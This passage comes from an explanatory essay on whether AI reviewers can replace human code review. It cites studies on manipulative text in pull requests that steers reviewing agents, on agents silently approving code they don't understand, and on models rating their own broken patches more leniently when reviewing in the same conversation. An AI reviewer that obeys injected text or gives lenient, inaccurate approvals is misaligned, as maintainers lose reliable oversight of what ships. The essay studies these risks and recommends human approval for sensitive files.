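The paper concedes that nobody has fully solved the problem of text in a pull request that manipulates the agent reading it. It also accepts that an agent may silently approve something it doesn't understand, and suggests requiring several agents to agree. That could block more bad changes, but several agents can still miss the same bug. When Yang and colleagues had another agent combine three reviews, the share of bugs found rose by only one to five percentage points, and the cost more than tripled.

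### Purposes that finding bugs does not serve

Review also spreads knowledge of the code and stops anyone from changing it alone. *The End of Code Review* suggests spreading that knowledge by having agents write explanations of each change. These could be better than a busy colleague's comments, but somebody has to read them, and a required review gives at least one other person a reason to. The paper also recommends pair programming and mentoring to make up for the lost conversations, but these would use up some of the time saved.

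Several developers whose writing Agarwal and colleagues collected worry about this loss. One wrote, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it". The researchers describe a possible vicious circle in which people who review less carefully understand less of the code, and so become worse at reviewing it. They call the missing understanding "comprehension debt". Other developers in the collection welcome AI reviewers for handling routine points and leaving people free to consider the design. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that even this can add to the debt, since a developer who only checks the overall intent may never learn how the code works.

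Developers also disagree about whether fully automated review makes code better or more secure. Some report that it finds real defects across several files, while others say it catches style problems and misses the serious ones. These are opinions, many from early adopters or companies selling tools, so they can't settle the question. Both sides could be describing their experience accurately, because benchmark results vary so much between models and projects.

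An AI approval does nothing for the second purpose unless a person is also involved. GitHub recognises this for code that Copilot writes. It says that if a project requires approvals, approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change doesn't count, so someone else must approve it.

### Is an AI reviewer independent of an AI author?

When an AI system reviews an agent's code, it is usually the same product that wrote the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 agent-written pull requests that an AI system had reviewed. In 208,145 of them (84%), the author and a reviewer were the same product. Copilot reviewed most of its own work, while other products reviewed nearly all of Claude Code's.

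One product may run on several models, and two products may run on the same model, so the counts don't show how often a model reviewed its own code. Three of the four products that both write and review code left more comments on their own pull requests than on other products', which doesn't suggest leniency. But the differences were small for most pull requests, and more comments don't necessarily mean a stricter review.

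Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested leniency more directly in *Self-Attribution Bias* by asking models to rate code patches either in a fresh conversation or in the one where the model had just written the patch. In one comparison, they measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the model rated the patch later in the same conversation, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Ratings rose most for broken patches.

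Telling a model that it had written the code didn't have this effect. A project can therefore avoid much of the bias by reviewing the code in a new conversation, even with the same model. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Models may also prefer their own work when they compare it with somebody else's. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier research that found language models systematically favour their own outputs.

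On short programming tasks, models seem to prefer their own code mostly because of its style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other models judging the same pairs chose Claude's about 64% of the time. When only one solution included a written description of what the code did, Claude picked that one 84% of the time. After the researchers removed such style differences, no model showed a statistically significant preference for its own code. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that many earlier studies overstated the problem, because a model should prefer its own answers when they are better.

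Even a reviewer with no such bias could miss the same mistakes as the code's author. If the ferry project's agent misunderstands how the retry library counts attempts, another copy of the model may misunderstand it too. A different company's model might not, but similar training could lead it to the same mistake. Yang and colleagues found that pooling reviews from three different models worked no better overall than pooling three from one model. However, many of the pull requests in their test predate coding agents, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. None of these studies compared same-model and different-model reviewers on bugs written by an agent.

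### Which reviews to hand over now

The evidence supports using a current AI reviewer for a first pass over source code, especially for small changes of one kind. The reviewer should work in a fresh conversation and leave comments for a person to judge. It helps most with changes that would otherwise get no review, where even a reviewer that misses a third of the bugs is a clear improvement.

Letting an AI reviewer approve changes on its own is harder to justify. Yang and colleagues would allow it only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm, and Pereira and colleagues advise against it altogether. A project that wants to try it could use GitHub's path setting to let Copilot approve changes to, say, documentation pages. A person should still approve changes to manifests, CI files and agent instruction files, because the benchmarks don't show that AI reviewers can check them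 reliably.
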